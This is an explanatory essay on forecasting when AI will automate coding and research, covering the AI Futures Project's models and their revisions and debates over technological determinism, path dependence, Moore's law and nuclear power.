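The AI Futures Project released a successor, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, scaled up for improvements in software. If better methods reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has risen tenfold. As AI systems improve, they contribute more coding and research, which speeds up software progress and makes effective compute grow faster. In the model, an Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level.

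The model originally set that level by time horizon. The forecaster guessed what 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, and a curve relating horizon to effective compute converted that guess into a level of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the horizon's growth accelerates as effective compute rises. One user of the December version removed that acceleration and got a forecast of 2042 for an Automated Coder, while Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029.

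In August 2026 the team added two other methods. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecaster enters the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI could do the full range of coding tasks alone.

The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then extends the curve to the revenue that a company with an Automated Coder might have. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less directly connected to coding. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The team expects revenue growth to slow soon, so its median for the current rate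 is fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

### Working through the uplift method

A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1. If u₀ is the present uplift, u(t) the uplift after t months and d the doubling time in months, then:

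u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

The time needed to reach a threshold u* is:

t = d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

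| Change | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Threshold 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |

The threshold is the most speculative of the three inputs but matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters more, though it can in principle be measured today. A METR study found values of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who considered AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April had a geometric mean of 4. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after weighing these and other sources.

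Kokotajlo's doubling time also depends heavily on surveys. Anthropic's employees reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

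Lifland and colleagues argue that if employees exaggerate by a steady amount, the growth rate should still be about right. But subtracting 1 from the uplift makes the result sensitive to small errors in the earlier figure. If the true uplift at the start had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the rise to 4 would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

The full model lets the doubling time fall as AI takes over more coding, and allows for changes in the growth of compute and labour. Its uplift curve is still close to exponential far from the threshold, so the choice of shape affects the date less than it does with time horizons.

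### One model, three very different bands

In August the three authors published these forecasts for the Automated Coder, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |
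| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10th percentiles are five months apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Kokotajlo gives the milestone a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gives it little more than 50%.

The forecasters can reach different intervals with the same model because each chose his own ranges for its inputs and his own weights for the three methods, then adjusted the output by judgement. The unadjusted 80% interval would have ended soon after January 2035. Halstead cut the model's probabilities because he doubted the model, and his interval ends 15 years later. That adjustment accounts for more than half of his interval's width.

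Some of those doubts were about specific things the model leaves out. Halstead thought it plausible that AI's coding ability would improve faster than its reliability and judgement, in which case uplift would slow. He also noted that the model's spending data were out of date, which was a reason to expect earlier arrival. Lifland moved his forecast later because the model might contain mistakes and because it assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier and made it slightly more confident.

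The shape of the distribution can turn a small difference in how much progress an Automated Coder requires into a difference of decades in when it arrives. If it doesn't arrive during the current rapid growth in compute, each further step takes longer, because compute and labour will be growing more slowly. This is why the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should usually narrow the uncertainty, but could widen it if progress looked slow.

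Kokotajlo was more confident because the three methods gave him nearly the same date, "independently", as he put it. The agreement has some value because he guessed the inputs before calculating the results, and a badly wrong guess in one method would probably have produced a different date.

The three methods are not statistically independent. One person chose the inputs for all of them, and an error in the larger model they share would shift every date in the same direction. They also respond to the same events. When coding agents improved sharply in early 2026, time horizons, reported uplift and revenue all rose. The authors admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs to confirm their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

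This overlap limits how much averaging the estimates reduces their error. If three estimates have equal standard errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard error of their average is √((1 + 2ρ)/3) times that of one estimate. Averaging cuts the standard error by 42% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 7% if ρ is 0.8. Agreement between the methods therefore justifies at most a slight narrowing of Kokotajlo's band.

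### How the forecasts moved

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030 in April, then to November 2027 and January 2030 in August. Each forecast moved about two years earlier in eight months.

The AI Futures Project attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR's new measurements and several new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a good part of his revision came from lowering his estimate of what the milestone requires.

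Over a longer period, Lifland's forecasts moved both ways, whereas repeated moves toward earlier dates would have suggested that they had been biased late. His AGI median went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, before the 2026 revisions brought it forward again. Swings like these fit a band as wide as his better than a three-year one.

In November the team switched to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which all its authors now expect in 2027. Thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his previous median for it was about 2030. A company that no longer needs human researchers would hardly need human coders, so Lifland's August median of January 2030 for the Automated Coder is out of date, as is Halstead's of January 2029.

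The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large below 4%. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

To update the forecast, the team kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The date was later when the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 grow faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. This method uses the new evidence without redesigning the model, but it relies on a small group of runs that the team had considered very unlikely three months earlier.

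The team also ran simpler extrapolations. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own data on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Thezvi thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

The size of the August model's error depends on an uncertain measurement. If Anthropic's overall speedup was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be close to what Greenblatt expected. In Anthropic's main statement on METR's report, quoted by Mother Jones, co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that the size of the effect is hard to determine. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

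Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had not predicted the speedup. They considered whether the inputs or the equations were wrong, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

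## The case that technology follows one path

METR's trend line and the AI Futures models are both based on the assumption that companies will keep advancing AI much as they do now. Technological determinists have a reason to expect this because they believe technology follows its own course. If they are right, the slower paths that critics want forecasters to include may have almost no chance of happening, which would remove one premise of the argument that these forecasts are overconfident.

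### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend an unusually strong version of this view. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. They claim that, whatever people now choose, much the same inventions will arrive in a similar sequence and by similar means. Their argument has four premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so physical facts limit the order in which people can make them.
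2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention.
3. Humanity can't permanently give up a technology that brings quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no close substitute.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers is such a technology.

They conclude that full automation will come and that resistance can only delay it.

The least disputed part of the case is that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. To support the claim that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, Barnett and colleagues point to inventors who reached the same result separately. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876, lawyers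 for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues say AI follows the same pattern. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Their other evidence comes from isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem societies share often has only one efficient solution.

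Barnett and colleagues argue that governments have been able to restrain nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s also failed. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

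AI could in principle raise productivity in every kind of work, so a country that rejected it would fall far behind. Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to explain why companies would not stop at tools that assist people. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

### How much simultaneous invention proves

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases of simultaneous discovery, and in 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton found 261, according to a Brian Potter essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton noticed that people had been independently rediscovering simultaneous discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Ogburn and Thomas listed six men who claimed to have applied electricity to railways, and suggested that the electric railway may have been inevitable once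 trains and electric motors existed. Kelly (2010) argues that if invention converges in this way, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in a very similar order.

A long list of cases does not show how common they are. Potter cites estimates by Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, that 2% to 3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. If an invention's original inventor had not made it, and the chance that somebody else would were also 8% per decade, the chance of still lacking it after *n* decades would be 0.92^n, which falls to one half after about 83 years.

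Losing any one company would probably delay advanced AI by far less than the 83-year average. Once an invention is public, rivals have little reason to make it again, so the record leaves out many people who would have succeeded. The average also combines inventions with very different chances of being discovered independently. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) concludes that this is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much rarer for the rest. Advanced AI is plainly a big idea, and many teams are working on it.

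Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor was necessary, but it can't show what would have happened without the conditions the inventors shared. Hall and Héroult, for example, both needed a plentiful supply of electricity. AI companies likewise depend on the same few chip suppliers, read the same research and raise money from many of the same investors. If one company gave up, the others would continue, but a shortage of chips or a fall in investment could slow them all at once.

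### Determinism and the scale of analysis

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that "technological determinism" is better understood as a family of claims that differ in strength and subject. People on both sides often use the term as an insult or as a label for a single extreme doctrine. Some of the claims in Dafoe's family concern technology's autonomy, meaning how far its development escapes anyone's control. Others concern its effects on society. A person can believe that the printing press transformed Europe without believing that somebody was bound to invent it. The claims about autonomy matter most for timelines, because timelines forecast when a capability will exist, not how it will affect society.

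Dafoe also argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. Constructivists, who explain technologies by the choices and disputes of social groups, tend to study particular designs. At that scale, accidents and personalities matter a great deal. Across many societies and long periods, the same history can look much more regular. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar distinction in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but a bulb with a coiled filament of carbonised bamboo was not.

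AI milestones are general in Kelly's sense. An Automated Coder, for example, is defined by what it can do, so any design with that ability counts. The curves that forecasters extend are more specific, because they measure current AI systems, built with current methods and budgets. Even if machines will eventually write all software, they may not do so on the schedule that today's trend implies.

People choose which technologies to adopt, so regularity at the large scale needs an explanation. Dafoe proposed military and economic competition. A state that adopts a more effective weapon can conquer or intimidate one that refuses it, and a company that adopts a cheaper process can take its rivals' customers. The states and companies that survive are those that adopted the technology or copied it in time, whatever they would have preferred. Dafoe called this theory military–economic adaptationism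 and treated it as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a broader theory of selection that can also include constructivist accounts.

Competition is the strongest part of the case for a fixed path. It narrows the options most when a technology gives a large advantage, rivals can see that advantage, and those who fall behind suffer quickly. It has less force when the technology has good substitutes or when all the main rivals accept the same limit. It also takes time to work. A country that paused AI for three years might lose ground to its rivals, but it would still exist, and the disputed forecasts concern periods of about that length. Competition therefore constrains the path of technology over half a century much more than it determines the year in which a particular capability arrives.

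### What past societies did differently

Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, uses the same example of the Aztecs to challenge the evidence from isolated civilisations. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. According to Ferrara's *How The Inca Used Knots To Tell Stories*, the Inca Empire was also the only primary state without conventional writing, and used knotted cords instead. Even societies that developed elaborate writing, such as the Classic Maya, did not always keep it, according to research that the Field Museum (2022) describes.

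A determinist can answer that incentives differed. Carts are less useful on mountain paths, and knotted cords may have been good enough for keeping Inca records. Such answers are often reasonable, but they make the path depend on local conditions, which a forecaster would then have to predict. The comparison with Spain also gives little reason to think that technologies arrive on predictable dates, since Europeans had used wheeled transport for thousands of years by 1519 and the Aztecs had still not adopted it.

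Another answer is that ancient societies are poor evidence about modern ones. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, examines this answer in *No True Scotland*. He considers five ways to decide which societies count as properly technological, and finds a fault in each:

- Counting societies with monuments, roads and armies makes convergence circular, because the societies were chosen for having the same things.
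- Counting those that left great art favours builders in stone. The Kushans built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, and lightning destroyed them.
- Counting those that served their people well leaves out oppressive states that had important technologies.
- Counting those that survived leaves out too much as well, since states with advanced technology sometimes fell to rivals without it.
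- Counting those that led towards the Industrial Revolution requires agreement on its causes, which historians don't have. Coal, printing, population and culture would each pick out different societies.

The appeal to the Industrial Revolution is the most serious of these arguments. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought capitalism acts as an "economic force field" and makes technical change more orderly than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that agrarian societies were never static and that the difference is one of degree.

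A difference of degree can still justify giving ancient cases less weight, and Maas accepts that recent societies closer to our own may teach us more. But Barnett and colleagues can't count Aztec street grids as evidence for convergence while discounting Aztec porters as evidence against it. Determinists would have a better argument if they left out the Aztecs and relied on modern competition.

### Steering and rare events

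Drago's other main objection is that people can choose which technologies to develop first, a practice called differential technological development. Prerequisites still allow much choice. If two independent lines of research each have three steps that must come in order, the six inventions can arrive in 20 different sequences. Drago's example is computer security, where tools for attack need not come before tools for defence.

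He also points to solar and wind power, which governments and investors supported for years before they could compete with fossil fuels on price. The Apollo programme similarly brought forward technologies that ordinary markets would not have paid for at the time. Barnett and colleagues can explain the energy case, because they already accept that people can steer among close substitutes. Apollo is harder for them to explain. A determinist could say that it changed the date of the Moon landing without changing what was physically possible, but would then have to accept that a political decision can move a major technology by years or decades.

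Drago says the same about AI. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago argues that such choices brought general AI decades closer, and mentions that expert timelines have shrunk tenfold since 2020. The shorter timelines are weak evidence for this, since forecasters would also have moved their dates if progress was always going to be fast and they had only just noticed.

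He makes a stronger point when he complains that the Mechanize thesis is hard to test. Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about technologies in general but end with one about only those that offer a decisive advantage. If people leave a possible technology undeveloped, a determinist can say that its advantage was not decisive, or that its time has not yet come. To avoid this, a determinist would have to state the advantage and a deadline beforehand.

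Rare events are a separate difficulty for the view that technology follows one path. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed. If history contains many such moments, small causes can send it in very different directions, and the tendency towards the same inventions may be too weak to bring it back. A determinist can reply that most accidents cancel out and that even the survivors of a catastrophe would face the same physics and, eventually, similar incentives.

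That reply defends the claim that AI will eventually reach the same point, but weakens the claim about when it will get there. Suppose, hypothetically, that each year there is a 1% chance of an event that would set AI back by 20 years. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such event is nearly 10%. This barely moves a forecast's median but can push its 90th percentile out by many years.

### Arrival, order and date

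The thesis, as Barnett and colleagues state it, covers which technologies will come, in what order and in what way, but not when. The claims that a technology is bound to arrive, that the order is fixed and that the date is fixed are separate. We can state the difference exactly with the earlier notation for combining paths, where T is the arrival date of a milestone, P is the path, and E[T | P] is the mean arrival date on that path.

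- **Arrival:** on every path with real probability, T is finite.
- **Order:** if milestone A comes before milestone B, then T_A is earlier than T_B on every such path.
- **Date:** E[T | P] is nearly the same on every such path.

The variance between paths is small only if a milestone arrives at about the same date on each of them. If it arrives in 2030 on one path and in 2060 on another, the claim that it arrives either way is true, but an uncertainty band drawn around 2030 is still much too narrow.

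Most of the evidence supports the claim that a valuable technology will eventually arrive. Simultaneous invention and competition are reasons to think that if one group fails to build it, another will. Prerequisites suggest that some technologies must come before others. This evidence does little to narrow down the year, except where many teams are already close to the same result. GPT-4 came two years after the necessary computing power became available, but Barnett and colleagues worked out that date afterwards. Nobody knows which prerequisites are still missing for an AI that can do all human work, and the supply of computing power depends partly on how much companies choose to spend.

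In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy reviews research on innovation and draws a similar division. He thinks that people can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will tend to appear eventually. He therefore sees the order as less fixed than Barnett and colleagues do. Existing technologies can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and people have explored these combinations haphazardly, which leaves room for different histories. However, the useful combinations may be far fewer, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead.

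Barnett and colleagues treat the date as open, writing that people can hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about, and they founded a company to hasten it. Drago finds this inconsistent, because nobody needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable. It is consistent if automation is inevitable but its date is not, but then their theory gives no reason to rule out a slow path. Critics who share some of their determinism make the same point. Barnett and colleagues compare technology to a stream running to the valley floor, and in *Water Above the Ocean* a self-described technodeterminist replies that water can stay frozen for centuries. The essay gives the example of the British Empire, whose colonies it says were always going to become independent. India did so 171 years after the American declaration of independence, and with far more bloodshed than Canada or Australia.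 *human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable, but argues that societies can choose how to apply it.

A ten-year delay would therefore affect the two kinds of claim very differently. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ended in April 2030, on the condition that development went as fast as technically feasible. If that condition held and the milestone arrived in 2037, the outcome would fall far outside his interval, but Barnett and colleagues would have no reason to change their minds. Belief in a fixed path is also compatible with late dates. In *You Better Mechanize*, thezvi describes Mechanize's founders as expecting AGI to be relatively far off.

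Determinism about arrival can still change a forecast by ruling out the possibility that the milestone never comes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 15% chance of no arrival at all. The forecast has no 90th percentile date, because the total chance of arrival is only 85%. If the forecaster accepts determinism, drops the 15%, and scales up the rest in proportion, the chance of arrival by 2040 rises to 59% and the forecast gains a 90th percentile date. The forecast becomes earlier and narrower without any new evidence about the speed of progress.

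### What a trend forecaster has to assume

Someone who extends METR's trend line for a year or two does not have to hold any of these views. The forecast requires only that the same drivers of progress last until the forecast date. A person can expect next year's AI to follow the trend while believing that governments could stop it, just as an economist can forecast next year's growth without thinking that history has only one course. The AI Futures Project's condition of no substantial slowdown fits this position, because someone who thought the dates were inevitable would not need to state it.

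Other evidence for continuity doesn't depend on determinism. METR's original trend line covered six years in which companies changed their training methods more than once, yet the time horizon still grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. But investment grew throughout that period, so the record shows that the trend can continue when methods change and is much weaker evidence about whether it could continue after a loss of funding.

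How much continuity a forecast needs depends on its length. Suppose that each year carries a 10% chance of a break large enough to make the old trend useless. The figure is invented, but it shows how the risk accumulates:

| Years ahead | Chance that the trend is still intact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

Under this assumption, even someone who rejects determinism completely can reasonably extend the trend by a year. A forecaster who extends it by ten years needs some reason to think that breaks are much rarer than assumed, or that progress soon returns to the old trend line after one. Competition between companies and states could be such a reason if it pushed the survivors back to the same rate of progress as well as the same technology, but Barnett and colleagues argue only that it would bring them back to the same technology.

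## The case that institutions shape the path

Some technologies improve at a steady rate for decades, and many historians, sociologists and economists attribute this to what people and organisations do. People settle on one design, build on it, and plan around the rate of improvement they expect. If this is right, a steady trend doesn't prove that a technology follows a fixed path, because the trend can last a long time and still depend on decisions that could change.

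### How groups settled on a bicycle

The best-known account of this kind is the social construction of technology. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, adapted it from the sociology of science, where some researchers had begun to look for the same kinds of social causes behind true and false beliefs, such as physicists' belief in X-rays, which exist, and in N-rays, which do not. Historians of technology who follow this rule explain successful and failed machines in the same way, so they can't explain a design's success only by saying that it worked better.

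The method uses three concepts. A relevant social group is a set of people who see the same meaning in a device. Interpretive flexibility means that groups can see different meanings in the same device and therefore disagree about which problems need solving. Closure comes when the disagreement ends and the design settles.

Pinch and Bijker applied these concepts to the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, the relevant groups included its makers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel meant more speed. Young men enjoyed the speed and the danger, but others considered the bicycle unsafe because it threw riders over the handlebars. Long skirts also made it almost impossible for women to ride.

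*The Social Construction of Technology*, a later paper on the approach, explains that designers stop when the relevant groups accept that a device works for them. Sometimes declaring the problem solved is enough, and sometimes people redefine the problem. John Dunlop designed his 1888 air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not much mind. After riders using air tyres began to win races, cyclists came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. The low-wheeled safety bicycle had replaced the Ordinary by 1898, so Pinch and Bijker described the safety bicycle's invention as a 19-year process that began in 1879.

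Physics explains much of this outcome. A chain drive lets a small wheel go as fast as a large one, and air tyres are quicker on rough roads whatever anyone thinks of them. The groups influenced which problems engineers worked on and how long the Ordinary survived. A determinist could accept this, since something like the modern bicycle arrived anyway. The example bears more directly on dates, because if people can't agree within 19 years on when the bicycle was invented, they may also disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived.

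### Increasing returns and lock-in

Early users can also limit the choices of later ones. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the typewriter keyboard to illustrate path dependence, the tendency of early choices or accidents to determine later development even when alternatives were available. Four years later the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how this happens.

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, become more useful as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Half of the users naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Someone who prefers A gets these payoffs:

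- from A: a + r × n_A
- from B: b + r × n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing users, r is the benefit that each of them adds, and a is larger than b. This person chooses B anyway once B's lead is big enough:

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

If a − b is 5 and r is 0.5, B needs a lead of more than 10 users to attract those who prefer A. If the users who prefer B have the same preferences in reverse, everyone joins the leader once either technology is 11 users ahead, and the other never recovers. The lead moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails, so it takes 121 users on average to reach 11, and either technology is equally likely to win. A sponsor who recruits A's first five users raises A's chance of winning to 16 in 22, or 73%.

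People can end up adopting the worse of two technologies. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten users, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. Every newcomer picks A, although B would have been better after 30 users.

David argued that something similar had happened with the QWERTY keyboard, which Remington put on its typewriters in the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

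The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found that the Navy trials had poor controls and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists retrained on the Dvorak layout needed about a month to regain their old speed, and then gained less from further practice than QWERTY typists did. Later studies of hand movements found that the layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

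Liebowitz and Margolis damaged the example more than Arthur's model, because increasing returns can lock in a choice whether or not it is a bad one. But the model covers which technology wins, not how fast the winner then improves. Lock-in changes the date of a milestone only if the rejected technology would have improved at a different speed, and data on the winner can't show what that speed would have been.

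AI methods may have been selected more for their performance than by accident. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) describes neural networks as one branch of the field among others until benchmarks showed that they outperformed their rivals. But those benchmarks compared methods using the chips and data available at the time.

### Why missiles became more accurate

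Lock-in can explain why people stay with a technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wanted to know why engineers keep improving a technology in the same direction. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he argued that greater accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. The typical error of American intercontinental missiles fell from more than a mile in the first models to about a hundred metres in the MX missile by the 1980s.

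In MacKenzie's explanation, accuracy kept improving partly because people expected it to. Laboratories promised better guidance, the armed forces paid for it, and engineers built careers on delivering it. Each success made the next promise more believable. Anyone who doubted further improvement risked planning for a weapon that was already out of date. If the people involved had stopped believing in the trend, the money would have gone elsewhere and the trend would have ended.

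Comparisons between users of guidance systems support him. The Navy first wanted submarine missiles that could threaten cities, which did not require great accuracy, while parts of the Air Force wanted to destroy missile silos. Airlines used related systems, and once the error was down to roughly one nautical mile per hour of flight, they mostly wanted cheaper and more reliable equipment rather than greater accuracy. Manufacturers supplied it. Accuracy therefore followed different trends for customers with different aims, even though the physics was similar.

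This is good evidence that people chose the direction. It is weaker evidence about the rate, because confidence could bring in money but could not make a gyroscope more precise than its materials allowed. To separate the effect of confidence from that of physical limits, a historian needs a trend that people openly planned around and that later ran into such limits.

### Moore's law as a schedule

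The number of transistors on a chip followed such a trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020. That is 22.7 doublings in 49 years, or one every 26 months.

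Making chips requires lithography machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and these companies have to invest years before a new generation goes on sale. A supplier that is ready too early or too late ends up without customers. In the early 1990s the American industry began publishing roadmaps that listed the chip dimensions expected in each future year and the unsolved technical problems. Companies from other countries joined at the end of the decade, and the last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016.

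The published schedule could also speed up chip development. The 1994 roadmap listed chips with 0.18-micrometre features for 2001. Chipmakers tried to beat the schedule because they assumed their rivals would, and they were selling such chips in 1999.

The roadmaps did not create the trend, which was more than 25 years old when the first one appeared. Physics helped for most of that time, since smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Around 2005 that benefit largely ran out and clock speeds stalled. Later steps took longer than earlier ones, despite the industry's plans. Intel had intended to introduce its 10-nanometre process in about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019.

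Doubling chip density became harder, but growth in the number of researchers hid much of the difficulty. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce still at its 1970s size would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that took two.

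Physics and cost determined whether shrinking transistors was possible and worth paying for. Shared expectations better explain the regular pace, since they led companies to keep adding researchers at the right time. A forecaster in 1975 who extended the trend would have done well for 30 years, but only because the industry kept increasing its effort.

### The nuclear reactors that nobody built

Forecasters who extended a trend for nuclear power did much worse. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. The International Atomic Energy Agency projected more than 3,500 gigawatts worldwide for the same year, but the actual figure was about 350.

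Part of the error came from extrapolating a different curve, electricity demand. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and planners assumed this growth would continue. At that rate, demand would have risen more than sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Utilities that had ordered reactors to meet the forecast demand no longer needed them.

American nuclear plants begun between 1966 and 1977 also cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. High interest rates made long construction times very expensive, and safety rules changed while plants were being built. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they placed no new orders for decades.

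Orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often blame for the collapse. The accident led to stricter rules, which raised the cost of plants under construction.

Nuclear power developed very differently in France, although the physics was the same. After the oil shock of 1973, the French government committed the state utility to a large series of similar reactors, which by the 1990s produced about three quarters of the country's electricity. In South Korea, construction costs even fell over time, according to a 2016 comparison by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The high American costs therefore resulted partly from how Americans regulated, financed and organised construction.

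Physics explains very little of the shortfall, because nuclear reactors worked. Demand and cost explain most of the American decline, and government choices explain much of the difference between countries. Nobody can assign exact shares to these causes, because regulation affected cost, which affected what governments would support. Determinists point out that coal and gas were also close substitutes for nuclear power.

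The projections concerned how many reactors people would build, not whether anyone could build one. The comparison with AI is therefore closest when a gain in capability depends on construction, as when a company needs much larger data centres to train its next model. It is less relevant when the gain comes from a better algorithm.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known account of AI in this tradition, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) center their argument on the difference between having a technology and using it widely. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject technological determinism, particularly the idea that AI itself determines its future. They separate three processes that happen at different speeds: researchers develop methods, companies build applications, and people adopt them. They expect transformative effects on the economy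 and society to take decades.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides adoption further. In software, for example, large language models are a method, an AI code editor is an application, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters. In the last stage, which he calls adaptation, software might become extremely personalised.

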